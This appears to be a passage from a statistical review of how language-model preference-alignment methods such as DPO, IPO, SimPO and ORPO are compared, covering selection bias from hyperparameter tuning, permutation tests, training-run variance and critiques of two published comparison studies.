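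Their remedy lets evaluators check the results any number of times. For each ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each item that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is no better, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. To handle all the pairs together, the procedure considers every possible ordering of the models. For each ordering, it averages the money held by the gamblers whose bets should fail if that ordering is correct, and discards the ordering if the average reaches 20. It then reports only what the remaining orderings agree on. Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings, counting ties, so eight is about the most for which every ordering can be checked.

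### Reporting each method at its best setting

Researchers usually train each method with several learning rates and values of β, then report the best result. If they choose the setting by its score on the test benchmark, the reported score is too high on average, because the highest score is likely to reflect chance as well as quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose a researcher tries every combination of six values of β and four learning rates, the smallest grid that Gorbatovski and colleagues used. If all 24 settings are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will be, on average, 1.95 standard errors above the true win rate. With a standard error of 1.3 points, that is 2.5 points too high. The usual 95% interval around the best score contains the true win rate only 54% of the time.

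Testing all settings on the same prompts reduces the bias. If a lucky draw of prompts raises all 24 scores equally, it doesn't affect which setting scores highest. With a correlation of r between settings, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r), so r = 0.5 lowers it from 2.5 to 1.8 points. The interval then contains the true value about 77% of the time. The highest score still includes the error that all settings share, but selection doesn't bias that error upwards.

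Real differences between settings also reduce the bias. With two equally good settings and independent errors, the expected inflation is 0.56 standard errors. It falls to 0.08 if the true gap between them is twice the standard error of their difference, because the better setting then nearly always scores higher. The inflation of 1.95 standard errors for 24 settings is therefore close to a worst case.

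When two methods have the same number of settings and similar variation among them, the inflation roughly cancels in the difference. Unequal tuning favors the method with more settings. At r = 0.5, a new method with 24 settings would appear about 1.8 points better than an equally good DPO baseline with one setting, and about 0.8 points better than a baseline with four. More tuning can also find a setting that really is better, which is equally unfair to the baseline.

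Some evidence suggests that the problem is often mild. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models on the test data for two image or signal classification tasks and three language tasks. This inflated scores, but often by a small amount compared with other noise, and in many cases they selected the same model as they would have with separate validation data. Model rankings stayed essentially the same. These results support comparisons in which every method gets the same treatment. They are less reassuring when the win rates of alignment methods differ by only a point, because a small bias can then change the order.

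Researchers can remove the bias by selecting the setting on one set of prompts and evaluating only that setting on a held-out set. Luck on the first set doesn't affect the held-out score, so that score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, even if another setting is better. Splitting AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in half would make the standard error 41% larger, so it is better to select the setting on a separate validation set.

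If no fresh prompts are available, the analyst can correct the interval instead. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a correction that works for any dependence between candidates and adapts to the amount of selection bias. The correction is small for a clear winner and grows as the field gets closer.

### Differences between groups of methods

A comparison between two groups of methods can be significant even when no single pair is, because averaging several scores reduces noise. Suppose four methods with pairwise objectives each score 26.5% and four with pointwise objectives each score 25.0%. Every score has a standard error of 1.3 points, and every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. The 1.5-point gap between any two methods from different groups then has a standard error of 1.3 points, so z is only 1.15.

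The contrast between the groups is the average of the first four scores minus the average of the other four. With equal standard errors and correlations, its standard error is:

SE_contrast = SE × √((1 − r)(1/4 + 1/4))

This gives a standard error of 0.65 points, half that for a single pair. The same 1.5-point gap then has a z of 2.3 and a p-value of 0.02, and the minimum detectable difference falls from 3.6 to 1.8 points. The standard error falls less if methods in the same group tend to win on the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.6 within groups and 0.5 between them, the standard error of the contrast is 0.82 points.

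The analyst must choose the groups before seeing the scores. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. If all eight were equally good and an analyst compared the top four with the bottom four, the contrast would have an average z of about 2.05, which is significant without correction. A theoretical reason for the grouping helps only if it came before the results. A contrast run alongside the 28 pairwise tests also adds one more test to the family.

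This contrast treats prompts as the random sample, so its conclusion concerns averages over these eight trained models. It doesn't establish that pairwise objectives are better in general, or that any particular pairwise method beats any particular pointwise one. A single outlier can also determine which group has the higher average. On TL;DR, the pairwise methods average 91.1% and the pointwise methods 90.8%, but the pointwise average rises to 91.9% without ASFT.

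Testing a claim about types of objective requires treating each method as one observation. A permutation test assigns the eight scores to two labeled groups of four in all 70 possible ways and counts how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the observed one. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70 = 0.014, which Gorbatovski and colleagues obtained on every metric for their 8-billion-parameter models. The test assumes that every assignment would be equally likely if the type of objective made no difference. That assumption is doubtful when some methods are close variants, because four similar losses provide less evidence than four independent ones.

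## A controlled comparison of eight alignment methods

Developers of a new alignment method usually test it with their own training recipe, so a higher win rate may come from the starting model, the data or the tuning rather than the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues held most of these fixed. They compared four pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO, ASFT) and concluded that whether a method is pairwise or pointwise matters more for quality than which score its loss uses. Their published scores and errors support a difference between the two groups for the larger models. The evidence for that difference is weaker for the 3-billion-parameter model, and the evidence for any ranking within a group is weaker still.

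### A common starting point

In the main tests, every method started from the same SFT model for a given base model. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for one epoch on UltraChat, a set of 207,865 chat examples, then applied each method using the 61,135 preference pairs in UltraFeedback. The TL;DR test used Llama 3.2 3B with its own data, 41,947 summaries for SFT and 73,396 preference pairs.

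ORPO and ASFT did not fit this scheme because both originally start from a base model and add the SFT loss to the preference loss. ASFT's preference loss simplifies to −log π(y_w|x) − log(1 − π(y_l|x)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The first term is already the SFT loss on the preferred answer, so the original ASFT counts that loss twice.

The researchers therefore dropped the extra SFT loss and ran SFT as a separate stage. They checked this on Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback as the only data for both stages. ORPO gained 9.3 points of length-controlled (LC) win rate. ASFT's LC win rate rose only from 14.5% to 16.4%, which is not a statistically separable difference (z is about 1.5 even if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5). However, its Arena-Hard score rose from 7.5% to 10.6%, with a z of 3.6 if the scores are independent. Keeping the extra SFT loss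 after a separate SFT stage was worse than either alternative, with LC win rates of 13.4% for ORPO and 11.4% for ASFT.

The second change was to multiply the log-odds in both losses by β, as DPO does with its log-ratio. The original losses correspond to β = 1. On Llama 3.1 8B with the UltraChat start, tuning β added 3.46 points to ORPO's LC win rate and 8.27 to ASFT's.

### Tuning and judging

The researchers planned to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method, but the grids ended up unequal. For SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B, they tried only one learning rate and fixed the margin at half of β, because SimPO's developers had already worked with the same data and model size. They also skipped the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO on the Llama models, because performance had steadily worsened as the rate fell.

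According to the published lists, the researchers tried 7 settings for SimPO on the 8B model, 18 each for DPO and IPO, and 24 for ORPO. In total, the pairwise methods had 67 settings and the pointwise methods had 112. Each reported AlpacaEval score is the best in its method's sweep, so any selection bias would have favored the pointwise methods, and unequal tuning is unlikely to explain a pairwise lead on this model. Unequal tuning is harder to rule out on Mistral, where the researchers also tried seven values of SimPO's margin and 11 values of β for ORPO, more than for any other method.

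The whole project took about 651 GPU-days. One run used eight A100 GPUs for three to six hours, or one to two GPU-days, so the total is enough for several hundred runs. Few teams that propose a method would have enough compute to tune all the competing methods this thoroughly.

The researchers also tested the two Llama models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge scores out of 10. The judge was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, whereas TL;DR, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard all had GPT judges.

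### Llama 3.2 3B

On TL;DR, as shown earlier, ASFT is the only method that might be separable from any of the others. The table gives the results for models trained on UltraFeedback. "Top three" is the mean LC win rate of a method's three best settings.

| Method | Objective | 3B: best LC | 3B: top three | 8B: best LC | 8B: top three | 8B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.43 | 11.17 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 |
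| IPO | pairwise | 11.24 | 11.16 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.56 | 10.17 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.67 | 10.04 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.36 | 9.81 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.33 | 10.23 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.62 | 10.39 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.63 | 9.89 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 |

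Every method at least doubled the 3B SFT model's score of 5.02%, but the eight methods differ from one another by at most 1.1 points. IPO leads NCA by 0.91 points. With errors rescaled from the raw win rates, as for the Mistral scores earlier, that gap has a z of 0.7 if the scores are independent and 1.0 at r = 0.5. The largest gap, 1.1 points between DPO and NCA, would have a z of about 1.2. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the 3B results "statistically similar" because the intervals overlap, and they are right that no pair is separable on this metric. But the results don't show that the methods are equivalent. At r = 0.5, the 90% interval for IPO's lead over NCA runs from about −0.7 to 2.5 points, and 2.5 points would be a large gain on a score of 10%.

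On Arena-Hard, however, the 95% intervals for IPO and Cal-DPO do not overlap. IPO scored 6.8% (5.8% to 7.9%) and Cal-DPO scored 4.8% (3.9% to 5.7%). Assuming independence, the difference has a z of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.005. The intervals for IPO and NCA (5.1%) overlap by 0.1 points, but the z for their difference is still 2.6.

On these figures, neither pair is significant after correction for 28 tests, and the Arena-Hard errors are probably somewhat too small because the benchmark has two judgments for each prompt. Enlarging the errors by a quarter lowers the z for IPO and Cal-DPO to 2.2, and a correlation of 0.5 between the methods would raise it to about 3.1. The pair is therefore borderline, though the two methods certainly do not have the same score.

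### Llama 3.1 8B

The gap is much wider on the larger model, where the pairwise methods have LC win rates of 26.8% to 28.3% and the pointwise methods have 20.8% to 23.2%. IPO leads NCA by 4.97 points. The z for this difference would be 4.3 with the printed errors, but with the rescaled errors it is 2.6 for independent scores and 3.6 for scores correlated at r = 0.5.

The raw win rates are easier to interpret because their errors need no correction. IPO (24.43%) and SimPO (25.62%) lead NCA (18.67%) and Cal-DPO (18.85%) by 5.6 to 7.0 points. Even if the scores are independent, all four gaps have a z between 3.2 and 4.0, above the Bonferroni threshold of 3.12 for 28 comparisons.

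Arena-Hard gives a fuller picture. Each cell below shows the pairwise method's lead in points, followed by its z for independent scores.

| | APO-Zero | NCA | Cal-DPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.7 (1.3) | 3.9 (3.2) | 3.8 (3.1) | 5.5 (4.5) |
| IPO | 1.8 (1.5) | 4.0 (3.6) | 3.9 (3.5) | 5.6 (5.0) |
| SimPO | 4.2 (3.1) | 6.4 (5.1) | 6.3 (5.0) | 8.0 (6.4) |
| ORPO | 3.6 (2.6) | 5.8 (4.5) | 5.7 (4.4) | 7.4 (5.7) |

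Fourteen of the 16 gaps are significant when tested individually. About a dozen also pass the Bonferroni threshold, though some pass so narrowly that rounding could change the result. Eight would still pass if the errors were a quarter larger. The exceptions are the gaps between APO-Zero and both DPO and IPO, which are not separable. One type of objective therefore does not rank clearly above the other, even on the model where they differ most.

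According to the caption of a chart of the 8B results, the pairwise methods score higher "while remaining within overlapping confidence intervals". If that refers to the two groups, the overlap rule is again too loose. With realistic errors, IPO's LC interval runs from 25.5% to 30.9% and NCA's from 20.5% to 25.9%. These overlap by 0.4 points, yet even an unpaired test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.01.

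Gorbatovski and colleagues also write that all the methods perform similarly to DPO or worse after tuning. On the 8B model, however, DPO has the lowest score of the four pairwise methods on both benchmarks. SimPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO on Arena-Hard has a z of 1.8 if the scores are treated as independent. It would probably pass 1.96 in a paired test, but not after a correction for multiple comparisons. No other method is clearly better than DPO in this table, but the data don't rule out one that is 2 or 3 points better.

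### Mistral 7B

On Mistral, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on all three metrics, but the evidence for individual pairs is weaker than on Llama 3.1 8B. The printed standard errors for LC win rate are implausibly small. With realistic errors, IPO's 3.05-point lead over NCA has a z of 1.6 if the scores are independent, or 2.2 if they correlate at r = 0.5. SimPO's lead over Cal-DPO is 0.57 points, well within the noise. The raw win rates of IPO and SimPO are 3.4 to 5.5 points above those of NCA and Cal-DPO, with z from 1.9 to 3.1, again assuming independence.

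One gap within the pairwise group is larger than some gaps between groups. SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9%, a difference of 6.4 points with a z of 4.7. IPO's lead over NCA, which is in a different group, is 3.9 points. Some of SimPO's advantage may come from the extra sweep over its margin, but SimPO and IPO are hard to describe as interchangeable on this benchmark.

### The permutation test over 70 groupings

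Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the groups as a whole with the permutation test described earlier. The p-value is the share of the 70 possible groupings with a lead at least as large as the observed one.

For example, in the LC scores at 3B, the pairwise methods lead by 0.49 points on average. Replacing SimPO with either of two pointwise methods, ASFT or Cal-DPO, makes the lead slightly larger, as does replacing SimPO and ORPO with both. Including the real grouping, 4 of the 70 possible groupings give a lead at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.057.

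| Metric | 3B: pairwise lead (p) | 8B: pairwise lead (p) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, LC | 0.49 (0.057) | 5.13 (0.014) |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 (0.014) | 7.36 (0.014) |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 (0.014) | 4.85 (0.014) |
| MT-Bench (marks out of 10) | 0.01 (0.443) | 0.25 (0.014) |

The test gives its minimum p-value of 0.014 only when each of the four pairwise methods outscores each of the four pointwise ones, because only then does the real grouping have the largest difference of any possible grouping. When this happens, the size of the lead does not affect the p-value. Leads of 1.40 and 4.85 points both give 0.014, and a lead of 0.01 would too.

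This explains how the raw win rate at 3B can reach the minimum even though individual methods overlap. SimPO (11.94%) leads Cal-DPO (10.15%) by 1.79 points, with a z of 1.3 for independent scores and 1.9 at r = 0.5, so even this pair is not separable. But a difference between averages of four scores has less noise. If every score has an error of about 0.97 points, the 1.51-point contrast has a standard error of 0.68 at r = 0 and 0.48 at r = 0.5, for a z of 2.2 or 3.1. "Statistically similar" is therefore too strong for the 3B results as a whole. The paper calls the permutation results at this size mixed.

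Several of the methods are closely related, which violates the test's assumption that all 70 arrangements are equally likely. In a simplified setting with a generic score, DPO, SimPO and ORPO have the same loss. In *RAINBOW PO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude from the formulas that ORPO's preference loss is approximately a DPO loss without a reference model, with length normalization and a β that varies by prompt. If whatever raised or lowered one of these three methods also moved the other two, so that they always stayed together, only 10 arrangements would remain and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.10.

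The p-values are also one-sided, which is valid only if the researchers predicted the direction beforehand. They do cite older work on ranking algorithms in which pairwise losses often did better. A two-sided test would double the minimum p-value to 0.029.

Six of the eight tests reach the minimum p-value, but they are far from independent. The raw and LC win rates come from the same verdicts on the same answers, and all four metrics at 8B evaluate the same eight trained models. If SimPO's training run happened to turn out unusually well, it would probably do well on all of them, so multiplying the p-values would be wrong. If the metrics agreed perfectly, the four tests at 8B would amount to one, with p = 0.014. A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would require p below 0.006, but splitting eight methods into two groups of four cannot produce a p-value that low. The MT-Bench result adds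 some evidence because a different judge reproduced the ordering at 8B, though only on the same models.

### The three best settings

A single best score may depend on one lucky setting, so Gorbatovski and colleagues also report the mean and standard deviation of each method's scores at its three best settings.

ORPO's score changes most when methods are compared by the mean of their top three settings instead of their single best. Its best LC win rate on the 8B model is 28.25%, the highest of all eight methods, but its top-three mean is 25.67%, with a standard deviation of 2.28 points. Its second and third settings therefore average 24.4%, nearly 4 points below its best. Ranked by top-three mean, ORPO falls from first to last among the pairwise methods. The drop from best score to top-three mean is 1.1 points for IPO and 0.7 for DPO and SimPO.

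ORPO with β = 1 scored 24.79%, so the benefit of tuning β on this model seems to come largely from one setting. That setting may be a real but narrow peak, or it may be luck, because the researchers picked it out of 24 settings and its 3.46-point gain has a z of about 1.8 if the two scores are independent and 2.5 if they are correlated at r = 0.5. A user who can't run a fine search would do better to expect about 25% from ORPO.

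At 8B, the pairwise methods still score higher than the pointwise methods when each method's three best settings are averaged. The lowest pairwise mean is 25.67% and the highest pointwise mean is 22.75%, so the division doesn't depend on one lucky setting per method. At 3B the groups overlap, with the pointwise methods Cal-DPO and NCA having higher means than the pairwise methods SimPO and ORPO. Because the three settings were the best of many, the means are selected scores too. Their standard deviations measure sensitivity to settings, not the error from the choice of prompts.

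The amount of SFT data can also change the methods' ranking. The researchers repeated the 8B comparison with SFT models trained on 1% to 100% of UltraChat. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score with 5% to 10% of the data, and above 5% the pairwise methods were generally ahead. But at 3%, ASFT, which came last with the full data, beat the other pointwise methods as well as ORPO and SimPO.

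### Mathematics tests without a judge

The win rates may reflect only a GPT-4 bias toward the style of models trained with pairwise losses. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning and scored them on six benchmarks with verifiable answers. Each model answered every question eight times, or 32 times for the two small AIME competition sets, and the researchers averaged the results over four random seeds.

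At 7B, the pairwise methods average 28.9% to 30.2% over the six benchmarks and the pointwise methods 28.4% to 29.4%. The paper describes them as comparable. Applying its permutation test to these eight averages gives p = 3/70 = 0.043, about as strong as the LC result at 3B, so "comparable" again leaves out a slight tendency in favor of the pairwise methods. At 14B the two ranges do not overlap, with 31.5% to 32.8% for pairwise and 30.8% to 31.0% for pointwise.

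The ranking of the methods varies across the six benchmarks. At 14B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one by at least 3.0 points on MATH500 and at least 0.8 points on AMC23. But on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Cal-DPO had the highest accuracy of the eight at 87.6%, and on Minerva SimPO had the lowest at 18.2%. The errors in the tables are standard deviations over seeds, and those for the averages are mostly well under 1 point. They do not include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Testing whether each pair of methods differs significantly would require the results on each question.

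Comparing pairs of losses that share a score and differ only in how they use it is cleaner. ORPO and ASFT form one such pair. The researchers built two more pairs, one from the score in AlphaPO and one from the score in a forward-KL version of f-DPO. This version replaces DPO's log-ratio with the negative ratio of reference probability to model probability.

| Shared score | 7B: pairwise | 7B: pointwise | 14B: pairwise | 14B: pointwise |
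|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO, ASFT) | 29.66 | 29.03 | 32.77 | 30.78 |
| AlphaPO | 29.45 | 29.22 | 31.58 | 29.23 |
| Forward KL | 26.73 | 26.43 | 28.39 | 27.50 |

The pairwise version does better in all six comparisons, by larger margins at 14B. This is arguably better evidence than the permutation test, because each row changes only one thing. But the last row weakens the other half of the paper's claim, that the choice of score is secondary. At 14B, replacing DPO's score with the forward-KL score lowers performance by 4.4 points, while switching from a pairwise to a pointwise loss with the forward-KL score lowers it by 0.9. The choice between log-ratio and log-odds seems to matter little, but a poor score can lower performance more than a pointwise objective does.

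### Prompt-specific bias as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to prompt-specific bias, the average score a model gives to all answers to one prompt. A model may rank the answers to each prompt correctly but still give both answers to prompt A high scores and both answers to prompt B low ones.

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so shifting both by the same amount doesn't change it. A pointwise loss also depends on their level, so training can reduce it without improving the ranking. With β = 1, for example, shifting both scores equally lowers the ASFT loss until σ(r_w) + σ(r_l) = 1.

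The hypothesis is that removing such biases uses some of the model's capacity, which a pairwise method can instead use on pairs it still ranks wrongly. On a very hard task, a small model has too little capacity to remove the bias, so both kinds of loss do about equally well. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to remove the bias and still rank the pairs correctly. The difference should therefore appear at intermediate difficulty. This matches the results, which show little difference on TL;DR (easy) and on UltraFeedback at 3B (hard), but a clear gap at 8B and on Mistral.

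A toy experiment shows that the mechanism can work. The researchers generated 2,000 artificial prompts, each with two answers of random quality, and in one condition added a bias of 0.9 to both answers' scores for half the range of prompts. They trained neural networks with one to eight hidden units to rank the answers and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. All the losses were equally accurate without the added bias, but when it was present, the pointwise losses removed more of it, as predicted. The accuracy of the two types of loss overlapped with one hidden unit, differed visibly with three, and converged with more than four.

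The evidence from the real models is less complete. At 8B, prompts account for a larger share of the variation in scores under pairwise training, as the hypothesis predicts, but the 3B results are mixed on both tasks. The correlation at 8B does not show that removing bias caused the lower win rates. The paper also does not measure a task's difficulty independently of the results, so a small gap can be explained by the task being either too easy or too hard. A more direct test would penalize prompt-level bias in a pairwise loss and check whether its advantage disappeared.

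Part of the pattern may also come from measuring gaps in percentage points. On Arena-Hard at 3B, the pairwise methods IPO and SimPO average 6.6%, while NCA and Cal-DPO average 4.95%, so the pairwise methods' odds of winning are 1.36 times as high. At 8B the averages are 20.3% and 15.15%, and the odds are 1.43 times as high. The gap in points triples, but the odds ratio barely changes. On AlpacaEval's raw win rate, however, the odds ratio for the same four methods rises from 1.13 to 1.45, so the advantage there seems to grow with model size.

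### How the claim changed between versions

The first version appeared in February 2025. In the abstract for an ICLR workshop version of the same work, Gorbatovski and colleagues already grouped methods by pairwise and pointwise losses. They proposed prompt-specific bias as the explanation in the May 2025 revision, and they present the mathematics tests as further confirmation in the 2026 conference abstract. If they ran those tests after settling on the grouping, the 14B result is stronger evidence than another metric on the old models would be, because nobody could have chosen the groups to fit it. In the conference paper's plain-language summary, which is more cautious than its abstract, they write that pairwise methods "tended to work better", especially on tasks of medium difficulty.

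Gorbatovski and colleagues changed one number in their May 2025 abstract in a misleading way. They credit the two-stage procedure and β together with gains of 13.45 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. The ORPO figure is the difference between its final 28.25% and the 14.8% of the original one-stage version, but the ASFT figure is the gain from tuning β alone. Measured from its one-stage version, ASFT's gain would be about 6.3 points. The two starting points also had different data, because the one-stage models never saw UltraChat. The 3.46 points that tuning β added to ORPO are a fairer measure of β's effect.

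### Other matched comparisons

Zhao and colleagues broke more than ten variants of DPO down into seven components, such as length normalization, a margin and the choice of reference model, and tested the components in one set-up built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They judged four of the seven effective. Their final method, which combines three of them, raised the model's LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.92% to 51.66%. This gain of 28.7 points is far beyond sampling error, but it is measured against the starting model, not a well-tuned rival.

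After separate parameter searches, they found that DPO did better than IPO on AlpacaEval 2, whereas IPO led DPO by 1.36 points on Llama 3.1 8B in the eight-method study. That lead is weak evidence, with a z of about 1 at r = 0.5, so the two studies don't really conflict. They also found that adding SimPO's margin to DPO steadily lowered the score, which suggests that a component that helps one loss may not help another. The winner's curse also applies to components chosen by their scores on the same 805 prompts.

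In its own 2025 paper, AlphaPO led SimPO by 3.3 points of LC win rate on both Mistral and Llama. When another team tuned every method for the Qwen mathematics tests, AlphaPO's pairwise version led SimPO by only 0.5 points at 7B and 0.1 at 14B. It trailed DPO by 0.7 and 1.2 points respectively, reversing its earlier lead over that method. These results do not refute the original ones, because the task and the metric are different.

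## Repeated training runs, answers and judgments

A published win rate usually comes from one trained model, with one answer to each prompt and one verdict on each answer. Repeating the training, the answers or the verdicts would change the score. The usual standard error accounts for variation in prompts, answers and verdicts, but not for variation between training runs. This omission doesn't affect a claim about one trained model, but it can undermine a claim about a training method.

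### Four sources of variance

Suppose researchers train a method T times, sample K answers to each of n prompts from every trained model, and collect J verdicts on each answer. The average win rate then has this variance:

Var = σ_P²/n + σ_A²/(nTK) + σ_J²/(nTKJ) + σ_T²/T

The four σ² terms are the variances from prompts (P), sampled answers (A), judge verdicts (J) and training (T). Retraining can raise or lower a model's overall score, and it also helps the model on some prompts and hurts it on others. The prompt-level changes average out over many prompts, so σ_T² counts only the change in the overall score.

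In the earlier example of a 25% win rate on 805 yes-or-no verdicts, a single verdict has a variance of 0.1875. Wang found that a beta distribution fits how a model's chance of success varies between questions well. Under this distribution, half of the variance comes from the questions and half from repeated answers, so the prompts contribute about 0.094. If the judge changes 5% of its verdicts when it sees the same answers again, σ_J² is half that rate, or 0.025, which leaves about 0.069 for the answers. We also assume that retraining shifts the whole score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table gives each term in squared percentage points.

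| Design | Prompts | Answers | Verdicts | Training | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 805 prompts, one of everything else | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| Ten times as many prompts | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Four verdicts per answer | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Four answers per prompt | 1.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| Four training runs | 1.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.31 |

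In the first row, the first three terms add up to 2.33. The square root, 1.53 points, is the ordinary binomial standard error. The ordinary formula includes the noise from answers and verdicts because that noise arises separately on each prompt and adds to the spread between prompts. A training run affects all 805 prompts at once, so the data from one run can't show how far that run moved the average.

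Variance from training matters even more when comparing two methods. If both have the same chance of winning on every prompt, the variance from prompts cancels in a paired analysis. The ordinary standard error of their difference is then 1.53 points, but including the variance from training raises it to 2.08. With unlimited prompts and one run per method, the standard error would still be 1.41 points, so gaps of up to about 2.8 points could not be distinguished from noise. Four runs of each method on the original 805 prompts would lower the standard error from 2.08 to 1.04 points.

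### Claims about a method

A researcher who writes that IPO beats DPO is predicting how models that other people train will compare, so the evidence should come from a sample of training runs. This isn't necessary for a company choosing which of two existing models to deploy, because it doesn't need to know how those models would have turned out with other seeds.

Wang likewise distinguishes the random numbers used to sample an answer, which act independently on each question, from the training seed, which can affect many questions together. In an extreme case, an unlucky seed makes training fail and produces a highly significant difference between two runs of the same method. Wang also examined pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would predict on the question-answering benchmark nq, and fewer did on HellaSwag. Seed variation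 can therefore be larger or smaller than the error from sampling questions, so researchers have to measure it for each task.

When studies don't repeat training runs, the usual reason is the compute required. *LIMIT* (2023), a study of instruction tuning with GPT-4 as a judge, mentions repeated fine-tuning as a way to measure variance but omits it for this reason. The reason is weaker for projects that already train hundreds of models to tune their settings. In the eight-method comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, four extra runs of each method at its best setting would have taken 32 to 64 GPU-days for one base model, at most a tenth of the project's total.

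### Twenty variants of DPO

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model five times with each of 20 DPO variants. The training pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K math problems, and the test used the benchmark's 1,319 held-out problems. A program checked the final answers, and the model always chose the most probable next token, so the test involved no judge and no deliberate sampling of answers.

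Li compared each variant with ordinary DPO using Welch's t-test, which treats each training run as one observation and allows the two methods to have different variances. A Bonferroni correction for 19 tests set the threshold at p = 0.0026. The table shows some of the results.

| Variant | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over 5 runs | Difference from DPO (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
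| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48% | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.87% | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

No variant is significantly better than DPO after the correction, and only SimPO is significantly worse. ORPO's lead is large relative to the variation between runs (its Cohen's d, the difference divided by a typical standard deviation, is 2.48), but its p-value is above the threshold. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO and that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about 1 point.

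Li states that the experiment has 80% power to detect a gap of 1 point, but five runs per method are too few for that. If both methods have a standard deviation of 2.27 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 2.27 × √(2/5) = 1.44 points. With so few runs, a t-test needs a true gap of about 3.2 standard errors for 80% power, instead of the usual 2.8. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 4.6 points for a single test and about 7.7 points after the correction for multiple comparisons. Even without the correction, the power to detect a 1-point gap is about 10%, and raising it to 80% would take around 80 runs of each method.

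The confidence intervals are correspondingly wide. ORPO's lead has an uncorrected 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Hinge's average is almost identical to DPO's, but the 90% interval for the difference is −2.7 to 2.9 points, so the data can't show that the two are equivalent within 2 points.

Some of the larger standard deviations show that some training runs went better overall than others. If retraining only changed results independently on each of the 1,319 problems, the standard deviation across runs would be at most √(0.25/1,319), or 1.4 points. AlphaPO's is 5.1 points, while IPO's is 0.75 and could come entirely from independent changes on individual problems, which a larger test would average out.

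### The seed bug and the untuned settings

Li discovered after the experiments that the seeds had not worked as intended. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training data, uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another one, and Li's framework didn't pass one. Runs with different seeds therefore saw the data in the same order. In the experiment with 20 variants, 12 each had exactly the same final loss in all five runs.

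This makes the standard deviations in the table hard to interpret. Every variant has some spread in accuracy, including those with identical final losses, and data order can't be the reason. In another part of the study, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds, as expected from the bug. Li does not name the 12 variants or explain why accuracy varied among them. If something else caused the spread, such as small numerical differences during evaluation, the five runs were not independent training runs and the tests don't serve their intended purpose.

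After fixing the bug, Li retrained five algorithms with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all lower than its original score. SimPO scored 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1%, down from 43.4%. Changing the data order was thus enough to move SimPO's score by more than 6 points with the same settings.

The repaired runs also weaken the conclusion that nothing beats DPO. All three IPO runs scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, above every DPO run. IPO's average lead is 3.2 points, with a Welch p-value of about 0.01 before any correction. Three runs are few, but this is evidence of a difference. The main experiment would probably have missed a difference of that size.

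Li also fixed each method's hyperparameters at what the paper describes as published defaults, and argues that tuning is unlikely to change the result. SimPO's settings make this doubtful. Because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, the same β of 0.1 gives it a much weaker signal than it gives DPO. Li set SimPO's margin to 0.5, five times β, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used a margin of half β on Llama 3.1 8B. Meeting Li's margin would require the preferred answer's tokens to be about 150 times as probable, on average, as the rejected answer's. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is real for these settings but is weak evidence of how a well-tuned SimPO would perform.

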